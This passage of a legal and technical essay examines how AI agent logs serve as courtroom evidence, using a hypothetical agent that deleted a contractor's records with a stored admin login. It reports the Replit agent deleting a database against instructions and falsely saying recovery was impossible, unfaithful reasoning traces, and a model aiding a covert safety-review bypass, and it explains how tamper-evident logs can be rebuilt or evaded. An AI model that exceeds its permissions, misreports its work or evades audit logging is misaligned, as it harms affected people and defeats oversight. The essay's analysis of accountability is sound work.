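Furman's report takes the opposite view, that the hearsay rule probably does not apply, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That reason seems weak on its own, since the rule covers statements by dead people, who can't be cross-examined either. But the rule at least encourages lawyers to bring living witnesses to court, and it could not have that effect when the source is a model.

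A court could also treat the people who built the software as the speakers. In *People v. Wakefield* (2019), a murder case, a program had calculated the strength of a DNA match. A New York appeals court decided that the program's creator, who had testified, was the speaker, but it did not rule out that an AI system could be one in another case. That reasoning would be hard to apply to entry 3, because the creator in *Wakefield* had chosen the program's statistical method, while no engineer at the developer chose the entry's words.

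### Is the agent's message its owner's admission?

Suppose the agent emailed the contractor in the firm's name after the deletion: "I deleted your records by mistake. I should have asked first." Under Rule 801(d)(2), a statement by a party's "agent or employee" about a matter within that relationship isn't hearsay when the party's opponent offers it. An AI agent is probably not an agent in this sense. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

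That description could help the contractor, though. If the software is the firm's instrument, the email is arguably the firm's own statement, just as an automatic overdue notice is the bank's. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong advice from its website chatbot and rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The case was about liability rather than evidence, but a US judge might find the reasoning persuasive. The contractor's position would be stronger if a manager had read the email and repeated the apology, because a party can adopt someone else's statement.

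Entry 3 would be much harder to treat as the firm's admission, because the firm sent it to nobody and Jones may never have seen it. The developer could make the same argument about a trace that its servers produced but no employee read.

The contractor doesn't need to call any of this an admission as long as machine output isn't hearsay. But the current rule also helps the firm, which could offer a message from its own agent blaming the developer's software without a hearsay objection. If Jones had written the same message, the hearsay rule would probably keep it out, because a party generally can't offer its own out-of-court statements to prove they are true. Bellin's proposal would treat the two messages alike, which is a good argument for it.

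### Business records

Lawyers often offer computer logs as business records. Rule 803(6) makes an exception to the hearsay rule for records that a business keeps as a regular practice, if someone with knowledge made them, or supplied the information, at about the time of the event. The contractor doesn't need this exception for entry 7, which isn't hearsay. The exception would matter for related records written by people, such as a support ticket in which an employee of the hosting company described trying to restore the archive.

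The business records exception doesn't reliably cover reports written after an accident. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railroad offered its train engineer's statement about a crossing accident as evidence. The Supreme Court refused to treat the statement as a business record because its main use was in litigation, not in running a railroad. The bookkeeping firm would have the same problem if it offered its own report on the deletion. If an AI system wrote the report, the firm would also struggle to identify anyone "with knowledge" as its source, though it could argue that the hearsay rule doesn't apply to the report.

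### Experts and summaries

The jury could read the log without help but would need an expert to explain how the software worked. For example, an expert who had examined the code could testify that a delete call had to wait for an approval. Under Rule 702, the contractor would have to show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that were reliably applied. An expert who used AI to search the transcripts would have to show that the search was reliable too.

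The seven entries fit on one page, but Jones's 600 approvals in a month might fill a binder, and the developer's two million transcripts would fill a warehouse. Rule 1006 lets a party summarize admissible records that are too long to examine conveniently in court, if the other side can inspect the originals. Since December 2024, the rule has made clear that the summary is itself evidence, whether or not anyone has introduced the originals.

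The summary has to be a fair account of the records. It can state that Jones approved 540 of 600 requests within one second, because the other side can check that count. That Jones approved them without reading them is an inference, which should come from a witness or from counsel's closing argument.

### Proposed Rule 707

Furman's committee worries most about AI output that resembles an expert's opinion but reaches the jury without an expert. For example, a police employee can run a face-recognition program and report the match without knowing how the program works. Rule 702 would not clearly apply, because the employee is not testifying as an expert.

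According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 for a new Rule 707, with the Justice Department dissenting. Under the version published for comment that August, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements if that rule would govern the same evidence coming from a witness. The draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments". The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, had in mind devices like electric scales and blood pressure machines.

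The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters objected that "machine-generated" could cover almost anything electronic, and some objected that nobody could say which instruments counted as simple. One commenter in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) packet complained that judges would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms.

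Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) warned that the rule would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence, since it seemed to let them use AI without an expert. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this," as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She seems to be right, because a rule that adds a reliability test can hardly make such evidence easier to admit, although it might prompt some lawyers to offer it.

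The Justice Department told the committee that it would prefer no rule, because trial judges could already demand an expert and the cases people feared had not appeared. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, replied that defenders were already seeing them. According to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, the American College of Trial Lawyers also wanted the rule, to stop parties from using AI to get around the safeguards that apply to human experts.

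On May 7, 2026, the committee discussed a much longer draft that replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", dropped the exception for instruments and required notice to the other side. The draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Members liked the draft but decided not to publish it yet. Furman's report to the June meeting of the Standing Committee, which supervises the drafting committees, recommended no action on Rule 707.

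The committee instead planned a mini-conference with technical experts and litigators, which Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) dates to October 15, 2026. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the conference was meant to decide whether Rules 707 and 901(c) were necessary and, if so, how to make them workable.

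The project seems unlikely to succeed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" it, amid concerns about the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI. Even if the committee goes ahead, the revised draft would need another round of public comment. According to the *Texas Law Review* essay, it could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest, so the contractor's judge would have to apply the existing rules.

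### Raw entries and AI-written analysis

The revised Rule 707 would probably not apply to most of an agent's log. Its definition of AI includes systems that make "decisions influencing real or virtual environments", which describes an agent, and the model produced entries 3 and 6. But the rule applies only to evidence that would count as expert testimony if it came from a witness. A person who had sent the delete request could testify to sending it without being an expert.

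A court would treat an AI-written analysis of the log differently from the log itself. Suppose the firm gave the log to another AI system, which reported that the approval box had misled Jones and that the developer's design was the main cause of the loss. A human who said that in court would be giving an expert opinion, so the firm would have to show that the system's conclusions about software accidents are reliable.

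Owens and Roth made a similar distinction for the committee, using the example of Cellebrite, a tool for extracting data from phones. In their view, a plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but an AI tool's conclusion about who the owner's key contacts are should have to meet the expert standard. A court could make this distinction without a new rule. In *Loma Deli Grocery Corp. v. United States* (2021), a federal judge in New York suggested that an algorithm's output would need an expert report but that the underlying data would not.

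An agent's log can mix copied records with text a model wrote. The summary that replaces the early part of a long run looks like any other entry in the transcript, but it is the model's account of what happened. A tool that turns a messy log into a neat timeline could cause the same problem if it merged two requests or dropped a failed one. Lawyers should establish, for each entry, whether software copied the content or a model wrote it, and offer the original as evidence if it still exists.

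According to the note to the draft, judges should also consider what records an AI system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. If judges adopt that approach, a firm that wants to rely on an AI-written analysis will also need a good log of it.

### England's presumption and the Horizon convictions

English courts have been more trusting of computers, presuming that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. From 1984, an act of Parliament required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this requirement, which it considered burdensome. It thought that most computer errors were either obvious at once or came from data entry mistakes. The repeal took effect in 2000, and the common-law presumption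 applied again.

At about the same time, the Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist, and the Post Office blamed the subpostmasters who ran the branches. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that used Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself.

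The Post Office also sued Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, over a shortfall of about £25,000. Castleton, who had no lawyer at the trial, blamed Horizon, but the judge concluded that the system had been working properly. In 2007 the High Court ordered him to repay the shortfall and the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

A group of subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in May 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed most of the rest in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

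The presumption was only one cause of these injustices. The Court of Appeal based its decision on the Post Office's failure to investigate Horizon properly and to disclose what it knew about the system's faults. The two problems made each other worse because the presumption left subpostmasters to produce evidence of a fault, and most of that evidence was in the files of the Post Office and Fujitsu.

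The contractor could face a similar difficulty in an English court if the firm relied on its own log. The presumption would initially favor the firm, and the contractor would need to find a fault in someone else's software. It is also unclear what the presumption would mean for an AI agent. The server that wrote entry 7 either recorded the deletion correctly or did not, but the agent deleted the wrong records while all the software ran without an error message, so one could say that the agent was working properly or that it had failed completely.

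California's presumption is much narrower. Under section 1552 of its Evidence Code, courts presume that a printout accurately represents the data in the computer, but not that the data is true. The contractor would not have to prove that the printout matches the stored log, but the important questions, such as whether the log's entries are true, would remain open.

From January to April 2025, the UK's Ministry of Justice took evidence on whether to change the English presumption. It suggested exempting routine material such as text messages, digital photographs and breathalyzer readings from any new test, which is sensible because the 1984 requirement had become a nuisance by covering everything. But the consultation covered only criminal cases, and a reform limited to them would not help the contractor or a defendant in Castleton's position. Castleton most needed the list of known faults.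 A rule requiring a party that relies on software to disclose such a list would probably have helped him more than the right to argue, without documents, that the computer was wrong.

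## Does a log show what the agent did, and why?

Even if the judge admits all seven entries, the jury still has to decide how far to believe them. Someone may have altered an entry, or the log may be incomplete. The person or program that acted may not be the one the log indicates, and the reason the agent wrote down may not be what caused the deletion. A log can be reliable in some of these respects and not in others, so a witness who calls it "reliable" should say which ones.

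Nian and colleagues use a similar breakdown, arguing that an auditor needs five things from an agent's records: the action itself, the surrounding steps (such as retries and approvals), enough detail to tell whether the action broke a rule, the chain of people and programs responsible, and protection against tampering. Their list leaves out the agent's reasons, which makes sense for checking compliance. But the contractor also has to explain to a jury why a bookkeeping agent went looking for a login.

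### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash, the short string that experts use to show that a copy is exact, can also protect a log. In a hash chain, each entry stores the hash of the entry before it. The table shows a chain for the last three entries of the bookkeeping log, with made-up hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | This entry's own hash |
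|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 09:01:10, M. Jones clicked "Approve" | None, because the chain starts here | a41c |
| 6 | 09:01:12, delete the contractor's records, all years | a41c | 7be0 |
| 7 | 09:01:13, success, 48,212 records deleted | 7be0 | d29f |

The software computes each entry's hash from everything else in the entry, including the previous entry's hash. Suppose someone at the firm wants to hide Jones's part and changes entry 5 to "Approval box closed without an answer". The hash of entry 5 becomes, say, e803, but entry 6 still contains the original hash, a41c. An expert who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch and know that someone has changed the log.

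But a person who controls the whole log can update the later entries to match. They replace a41c with e803 in entry 6, which changes that entry's hash to 19d7. They then put 19d7 into entry 7, whose hash becomes b650. Every link matches again, and a short script could do the same to a million entries. The chain now ends in b650 instead of d29f, but this reveals the edit only if someone else recorded d29f.

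The end of the chain is also weak because no later entry holds the hash of entry 7. Anyone with access to the file could change or remove that entry without breaking a link.

More elaborate designs have the same limit. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that records an agent's actions on the user's own computer in a branching version of a hash chain. It needs only 448 bytes of data to prove that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000 entries. Zhang concedes that someone with full administrator control of the computer could stop the program, change the stored data and rebuild the whole structure. The bookkeeping firm has that control over its own laptops. Zhang proposes protected hardware and copies of the top hash stored outside the computer as remedies, but PunkGo doesn't yet include them.

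### Signatures and outside time-stamps

A digital signature shows that whoever held a certain secret key signed a record, and that nobody has changed the record since, so a lawyer should ask who had the key. If the hosting company signs its reply, the firm can't rewrite entry 7 without invalidating the signature. But if the firm's own software holds the key, the firm can sign the rebuilt chain as easily as it signed the original.

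In time-stamping, the firm sends the hash d29f to an outside authority, which adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. The authority never sees the log. If it stamped d29f at 09:02, a chain that ends in b650 won't match the stamp.

The stamp proves that the chain existed by 09:02, but not that its entries were true. If the firm asked for the stamp three weeks later, after the contractor complained, it had three weeks to edit the entries. A dishonest firm could stamp a true version and a false one on the same morning and later produce whichever suited it. Giving the final hash to someone who would notice a second version, such as an insurer, would be safer.

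Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection as 0 (none), 1 (append-only, meaning new entries can't replace old ones), 2 (hash-chained) or 3 (signed). Their scale is useful, but it grades the method rather than who controls it, so a log that the firm signs with its own key would get the top grade.

They also report that strong protection need not slow an agent down. A program that checked each tool call against a set of rules and wrote signed, chained records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to reply. Delay is therefore a poor reason for a company not to sign its logs, though it may have others, such as the cost of managing keys.

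### A draft format for agent logs

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format that combines these methods. It is an Internet-Draft, a work in progress submitted to the body that develops internet standards, and nobody has to follow it. It expires on February 19, 2027, unless a newer version replaces it.

The draft defines its chain with one formula:

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

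The software puts the previous record into a standard layout called JCS, so that stray spaces don't change the hash, then runs it through the hash function SHA-256 and writes the hash as 64 characters. A checker repeats this for every record and also confirms that each record names the one before it and that the times never run backwards.

Several of the draft's rules would have helped in the bookkeeping case. Every record needs an outcome, which can be "denied" or "failure", so a log in this format should have included the call that the invoice tool refused. Each record must also state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. A permission recorded before the action is better evidence of a timely check than one recorded afterward, which might describe a check that never happened. The last record of a run should give the total number of records, which makes it harder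 to cut off the end of the log.

The draft also has a serious drawback for someone in the contractor's position, because it bans raw inputs and outputs from the log and stores their hashes instead. Entry 6 would show which tool the agent called, but the parameters would appear as 64 meaningless characters instead of "delete the contractor's records, all years". The reasoning trace would also be stored as a hash. A hash can confirm the original text if someone else still has it, but otherwise the jury will never learn what the agent asked for.

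The ban protects privacy, since agent logs can contain clients' invoices and passwords. The draft lets a company keep the raw text in a separate, restricted system. A company that expects disputes should probably do this and keep the text for as long as someone could sue.

### Is the log complete?

A hash chain over the seven entries would verify even though the software never wrote an entry for the refused call.

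Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Hearsay*, a title that uses the legal term loosely. They added a hash chain to a coding agent called aider and made the agent's software falsify the log as it ran. The software left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

They also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the software rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one similar reason, 19 of 28 logs made with one model were missing tool calls. These logs looked complete, whereas the bookkeeping log contains a clue because the model's output happened to mention the refusal.

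Careful reading doesn't solve the problem. Dai and colleagues altered one detail in some copies of the logs, deliberately making the changes hard to spot, then gave the logs to three AI models and a panel of human volunteers.

| Reader | Altered logs it called altered | Clean logs it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
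| Human panel, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, so a trained forensic examiner might do better. Still, an expert's testimony that a log "shows no sign of alteration" is weak evidence unless the expert compared the log with something else.

The log was still very useful for understanding what had gone wrong. The three models identified the fault in 74% to 91% of runs with the log, but in 17% or less with only the finished code. A truthful but incomplete log is much better than no log, even if the log alone isn't enough to prove that it is truthful.

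Comparing two records was far better at detecting alterations than reading one closely. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of everything that passed between the agent software and the model, and of every program that ran. They then checked the log against the ledger for entries that had been left out or invented. In 84 runs for which they had fixed the rules in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms.

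The method was tested only on coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the test assumed that whoever ran the ledger was honest. A model that knew the rules got around them by copying a genuine sentence to a new place in the log, which worked in all 35 attempts until the researchers tightened the check. A dishonest firm could try the same trick by copying a real "M. Jones clicked Approve" from a harmless request.

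Few companies could run this comparison today. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents, and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

### One claim and five states of the evidence

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) explains why an intact log can still be incomplete. It describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. To make the claim checkable, the paper narrows it to emails with attachments sent in one month, and requires a permission, approved in advance, that names the recipient and the attachment. One server logs the permissions, and a separate mail gateway logs the emails sent. In the paper's invented records, the verdict on the claim changes depending on which records survive.

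| State | What the auditor has | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Nothing about what the agent sent |
| B | The agent's log, the permission and the delivery record for one email, which all match | That email followed the policy, but others may not have |
| C | A click in the agent's chat window and a delivery record, but no permission in a complete server log | The claim is false |
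| D | An email with no recorded permission, and a server log with that hour missing | Nobody can tell whether that email had a permission |
| E | A signed agent log that verifies and lists three emails, and a gateway log that lists four | The agent's log may be incomplete, or a person may have sent the fourth email |

State C is close to the bookkeeping case. Entry 5 records a click in the agent's own interface but doesn't link the click to the deletion. A permission that named "the contractor's records, all years" would be much stronger evidence that Jones authorized the request, although it wouldn't show that Jones understood it.

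Zhao and colleagues also prove that no signature can make a log complete. Their proof compares two months with identical agent logs. The agent sent two approved emails in each month, but in the second it also sent an unapproved one that it never logged. Both logs verify, so an auditor who reads only the logs must reach the same conclusion about both months, and "every email was approved" would be wrong about the second. The auditor needs a record that the extra email would have changed, such as the gateway's.

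Disproving the claim takes much less evidence, because one unapproved email is enough. This usually favors the injured person. If a firm says its agent never deletes anything without approval, it has to account for every deletion, while the contractor only has to prove that one was unapproved.

A court can rule without certainty, though. For example, it can accept that a log is probably complete because the software has recorded every test action for two years. A court also has to rule for someone even when an auditor could report that the question is undecidable, so in state D the result may depend on which side has the burden of proof.

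### Who acted?

Entry 6 shows a request under an administrator login. The hosting company's log would show the same login, but anyone at the firm who knew the password could have used it. The match is still convincing evidence that the agent made the request, because both logs would record it within a second of each other. It would be less convincing if the agent's log had stopped at entry 4.

Shared accounts and accounts with too much access are common. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The agents ran under service accounts with far more access than any one task needed, and reviewers found permissions that no job justified. The system logged its tool calls, but an internal audit found that nobody could trace them to the applicants' cases. The fix was to pass a case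 number through every tool, which required changing and retesting all of them.

Guda and colleagues prove that their final check approves a case only if its records meet all their rules, provided that every tool call goes through one control point. If an agent reaches a tool some other way, the call leaves no record and the check may still approve the case.

It is harder to tell which agent wrote what when several agents share a job and someone has copied their output into an email or a report without the logs. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's wording, so that an auditor with the key can later work out which agent wrote which part. Across groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, attribution fell to between 22% and 24%. These figures are for text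 rather than actions, and someone has to set up the signal beforehand. For a court, separate logins for each agent would be simpler and more convincing.

### Which record deserves the most weight?

When records disagree, the jury should generally prefer the one whose author had the least control over the event and the least to gain from a false entry. The records in the bookkeeping case run roughly from weakest to strongest:

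| Record | Who wrote it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 3, and anything the agent says about the deletion later | The model | It may be mistaken or made up |
| The other entries in the firm's file | The agent software | The developer decided what it records, and the firm can edit the file |
| The developer's copy of what went to and from the model | The developer's servers | The developer is a likely defendant, and the copy may expire |
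| The hosting company's log | The hosting company's server | It has no instruction, approval or reason |

Entry 7 reports the server's reply, but the agent software wrote the entry, so it belongs with the other entries in the firm's file. The hosting company's own log is the independent record of that reply.

The Replit deletion of July 2025 shows why the agent's own account ranks last as evidence. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's coding agent when it deleted the app's live database, despite instructions to change nothing. According to Lemkin's posts at the time, the agent said it could not restore the data. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway, and it worked.

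The agent's message would be excellent evidence of what it told Lemkin, but very poor evidence of whether the data was gone. Both the statement and the data's actual condition could matter in a lawsuit. If the bookkeeping agent had told Jones that the records were unrecoverable, and the contractor had spent $400,000 rebuilding them while a backup existed, the firm would say the expense was unnecessary, and the contractor would say it had relied on the firm's agent.

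Independence also depends on who is being sued. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched their ledger exactly. Such copies would be a strong check on the bookkeeping firm, which can't change them, but a weaker check on the developer, which in this case is also the provider. Similarly, the mail gateway in Zhao and colleagues' example is independent of the agent, but if the firm's own IT department runs it, a plaintiff suing the firm has reason to want another source.

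A second record can also repeat the first one's errors. Dai and colleagues made an agent's software change a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the record of what the model saw contained the same false result as the log. A separate record of which programs had run still showed the failure in all 11 runs where a test had failed. In the bookkeeping case, this is a reason to check the hosting company's log as well as the developer's, because only the hosting company recorded what happened to the files.

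### Does the stated reason match the cause?

According to entry 3, the agent looked for a login because the archive seemed to be a second copy of the invoices. Nobody can look inside that run to check whether this was the reason. But researchers can introduce a known cause for a model's behavior and check whether the model's explanation includes it.

In a 2025 study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, Anthropic researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user favored a certain answer (design described in Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning trace acknowledged the hint. Claude's trace did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek's 39%.

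Those models are now old, and later results vary widely. Young ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The lowest rate for any type of hint was 35.5%, for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer.

The figures also depend on the marking method. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 traces. A keyword search counted 74.4% as acknowledging the hint. Adding a panel of three AI judges raised the figure to 82.6%, while using Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the model had really relied on the hint gave 69.7%. One model ranked first by one method and seventh by another. An expert who tells a jury that a model's reasoning is "90% faithful" should expect to be asked which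 method produced that figure.

Young also found that, by a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. A company that logs only the final answers would lose most of these acknowledgments. A summary of the reasoning, which is all that many providers return, might omit some too.

Some researchers think these tests are too strict. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false, because a short text can't describe everything that went into an answer. Many of the traces labeled unfaithful counted as faithful under other tests, including more than half of them for some models. The objection is reasonable, since people also leave things out when they explain themselves. But an incomplete reason can still mislead a jury.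 Even if entry 3 is true, the decisive factor might be a standing instruction that the trace never mentions.

An exam question is also quite different from a job that takes many steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes in its research overview that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, but in other cases can be "performative", meaning the model keeps writing after it has settled on an answer.

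*Project Ariadne* (2026) gives an extreme example of the second kind. The researchers forced an agent to start from the false premise that humans are not changing the climate, and its final answer was almost identical to the one it had given without that premise. The reasoning in between can't have affected the answer much.

These findings suggest judging the two parts of entry 3 separately. The plan to look for a login was probably a real step, because entries 4 and 6 show the agent finding and using one, which it could hardly have done without some such plan. The remark that the archive looked like a second copy deserves more doubt. It may have been the reason for the deletion, or a justification for something the agent was going to do anyway.

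### Testing a cause by changing one thing

A better way to find the cause of a behavior is to change the suspected cause and see whether the behavior changes. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built a system that automates this. It runs a prompt 30 times, edits one part and runs the edited prompt another 30 times.

In one case, the model Gemma misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs. The code named two numbers "max" and "min", but "max" wasn't the maximum. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only one of 30 runs.

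Some of the causes the system found were instructions that a deployer might write. One model made up a file name for a tool call, apparently because it had been told to reply with "no other text". Without that rule, it replied that the file was missing. In another case, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review, and the system traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". A finding like that could shift blame from the developer to whoever wrote the instruction.

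Suppose the bookkeeping firm had told its agent to "finish every job without asking questions". An expert rebuilds the situation and finds that the agent deletes the archive in 24 of 30 runs with that instruction and in 6 of 30 without it. The instruction then accounts for roughly three quarters of the deletions, because

(24 − 6) / 24 = 75%.

That is above the 50% threshold in an ordinary civil case, so the contractor could argue that the instruction more likely than not caused the loss. Some US courts use similar reasoning in toxic chemical cases, asking whether exposure at least doubled the risk of disease.

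The test's 75% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 30 runs on each side, and it describes many runs rather than the one that harmed the contractor. The system's written explanations are less reliable than its experiments, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that many are probably partly wrong. They also gave an AI predictor three tools for reading a model's internal activity and found that none helped it predict what an edit would do. For now, an expert is probably better off rerunning the model than reading its internal activity.

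### Can an expert run the agent again?

Gruber and Hilgert found that one rerun can differ from the next. This happens mainly because a model usually chooses each word partly at random. Gemma got the code right in four of the 30 runs from the same prompt, so an expert who happened to get one of those would have reported no error. Reducing the randomness helps but doesn't guarantee an identical result, because small differences in how servers do their arithmetic can change a word, and one changed word can change everything after it.

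The model may have changed too. Providers update and retire models, and the version that caused the harm can easily be gone before a lawsuit ends. The agent's environment also changes. By the time of trial, the firm will have removed the administrator login, the invoice tool may have a new interface, and the contractor's archive will be empty. An agent that works on public websites may get a different page on every visit.

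If the log contains every reply the model gave, the expert can feed those replies back into the agent software without running the model. That would show whether the delete call had to wait for Jones's approval. The randomness in the model's choice of words wouldn't matter because the replies are already recorded. The expert needs the model only to find out how often it would have made the same choice.

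To allow both kinds of test, someone would have to save:

- the exact model version and its settings, and the ability to run that version later;
- the full text that went to the model at each step, including standing instructions, tool descriptions and any summary of earlier messages;
- every reply from the model, including those the software rejected;
- the code and settings of the agent software, including the approval box;
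- the state of the outside systems just before the run.

A log needs details of each tool call. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists the tool, the format it expected, the values the agent supplied, the result, and the later steps that used that result. A record of those later steps is easy to overlook, but it would show, for example, whether the agent chose the archive because of something in entry 4 or because of an older file it had read earlier.

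Most of this is text and takes up little storage. Keeping an old model available is harder, and only the developer can do it. The state of the outside systems is the hardest to preserve, because people don't normally copy a whole server before an agent starts work. In the bookkeeping case, a copy of the contractor's records from that morning would have made a realistic rerun possible and prevented most of the loss.

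## How does an injured person get the log, and what if it is gone?

In practice, someone harmed by another company's agent starts without the log and has to get it from companies that may be defendants. The example has so far assumed that the contractor already has all seven entries. In the United States, the contractor generally couldn't force anyone to hand them over until it had filed a lawsuit and discovery had begun.

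To reach that stage, the contractor has to allege enough facts to make its claim plausible. That is easy against the bookkeeping firm, because the records vanished while the firm's agent was working on them. It is harder against the developer, because the best evidence of a defective design is entry 3, which the contractor hasn't seen. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes this as a Catch-22, in which the company that controls the evidence demands a justification for access that nobody can give without already having access.

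The contractor could sue the firm first and add the developer after reading the transcript, but the developer's copy of the run might expire in the meantime.

### Who controls the data?

Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a party to produce relevant material in its "possession, custody, or control". Under Rule 45, the contractor can also subpoena a company outside the lawsuit, but the judge must protect that company from undue burden.

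It is hard to determine who controls the log when the model, the agent software and the hosting belong to different companies. Some federal courts, including those in California, find control only if a party has a legal right to get the data on demand. Others, including those in New York, also find control if the party has the practical ability to get it.

Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler applied the California approach in *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination suit over software that screens job applicants. The plaintiffs wanted data on the people who had applied to Workday's customers. On May 29, 2026, Beeler refused to order Workday to produce it, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood). Workday's contract allowed it to release a customer's data under a court order, but Beeler held that this did not give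 Workday a legal right to the data on demand. The contract also provides that each customer "owns all right, title and interest to its Customer Content", according to CDF Labor Law (2026).

Some of those customers had already answered subpoenas by telling the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Cen and colleagues point out that the data was on Workday's servers all along. Beeler encouraged the two sides to work together on a solution.

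An AI developer could make Workday's argument and say that the transcript belongs to the bookkeeping firm, but that should help the contractor get it from the firm. If the firm owns its transcripts and can download them under its contract, it has a legal right to them and should have to produce them, wherever they are stored. The contractor also has only one customer to pursue, while Mobley had applied for more than a hundred jobs. However, the contractor has to go to the developer for the full reasoning trace, because the firm probably has no right to a readable copy.

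The developer might also cite the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that stops some online services from disclosing the contents of users' communications in response to a civil subpoena. It isn't clear that the law covers messages between a business and a model. Even if it does, the firm, as the user, can consent to disclosure, so the contractor could ask the judge to order it to consent.

### What to ask each company for

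| Company | Method | What the contractor should request |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping firm | Rule 34 request | The transcript and any separate runtime logs; the permission settings and their history; records of who put the login in the shared folder; Jones's earlier approvals; staff messages about the job; contracts with the developer and the hosting company |
| Developer | Rule 34 request if it is a defendant, otherwise a subpoena | Its copy of everything sent to and from the model; the full reasoning trace; the exact model version; the code and wording of the approval box; its logging and deletion settings; a sample of other runs in which a tool refused a request; complaints about agents using stored logins |
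| Hosting company | Subpoena | Login and deletion records for that morning; the network address the request came from; any backups and when they expired; its rules for confirming a mass deletion |
| Cloud company, if the firm reached the model through one | Subpoena | Any stored prompts and replies; the account's retention settings |

The contractor should also ask for the log as an export that keeps the identifiers linking each tool call to its result, because screenshots might lose them. Cen and colleagues describe a dispute over the format of records from MiDAS, a Michigan system that automatically accused people of unemployment fraud. The state agency that ran it proposed to produce claimants' records by opening them screen by screen, printing each page and scanning the printouts. Lawyers for the other side said a single database query would be enough.

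Under Rule 30(b)(6), the contractor can also require a company to provide a witness who has prepared to testify on its behalf. A good witness could explain what the software logs, where it stores the entries and when it deletes them.

The contractor should request the original logs as well as any report on the accident. In *Mobley*, Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. A developer whose lawyers investigated the deletion could similarly claim privilege over their analysis, but it would have a much weaker claim to withhold a transcript that its servers stored automatically before any lawyer was involved.

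### Cost and trade secrets

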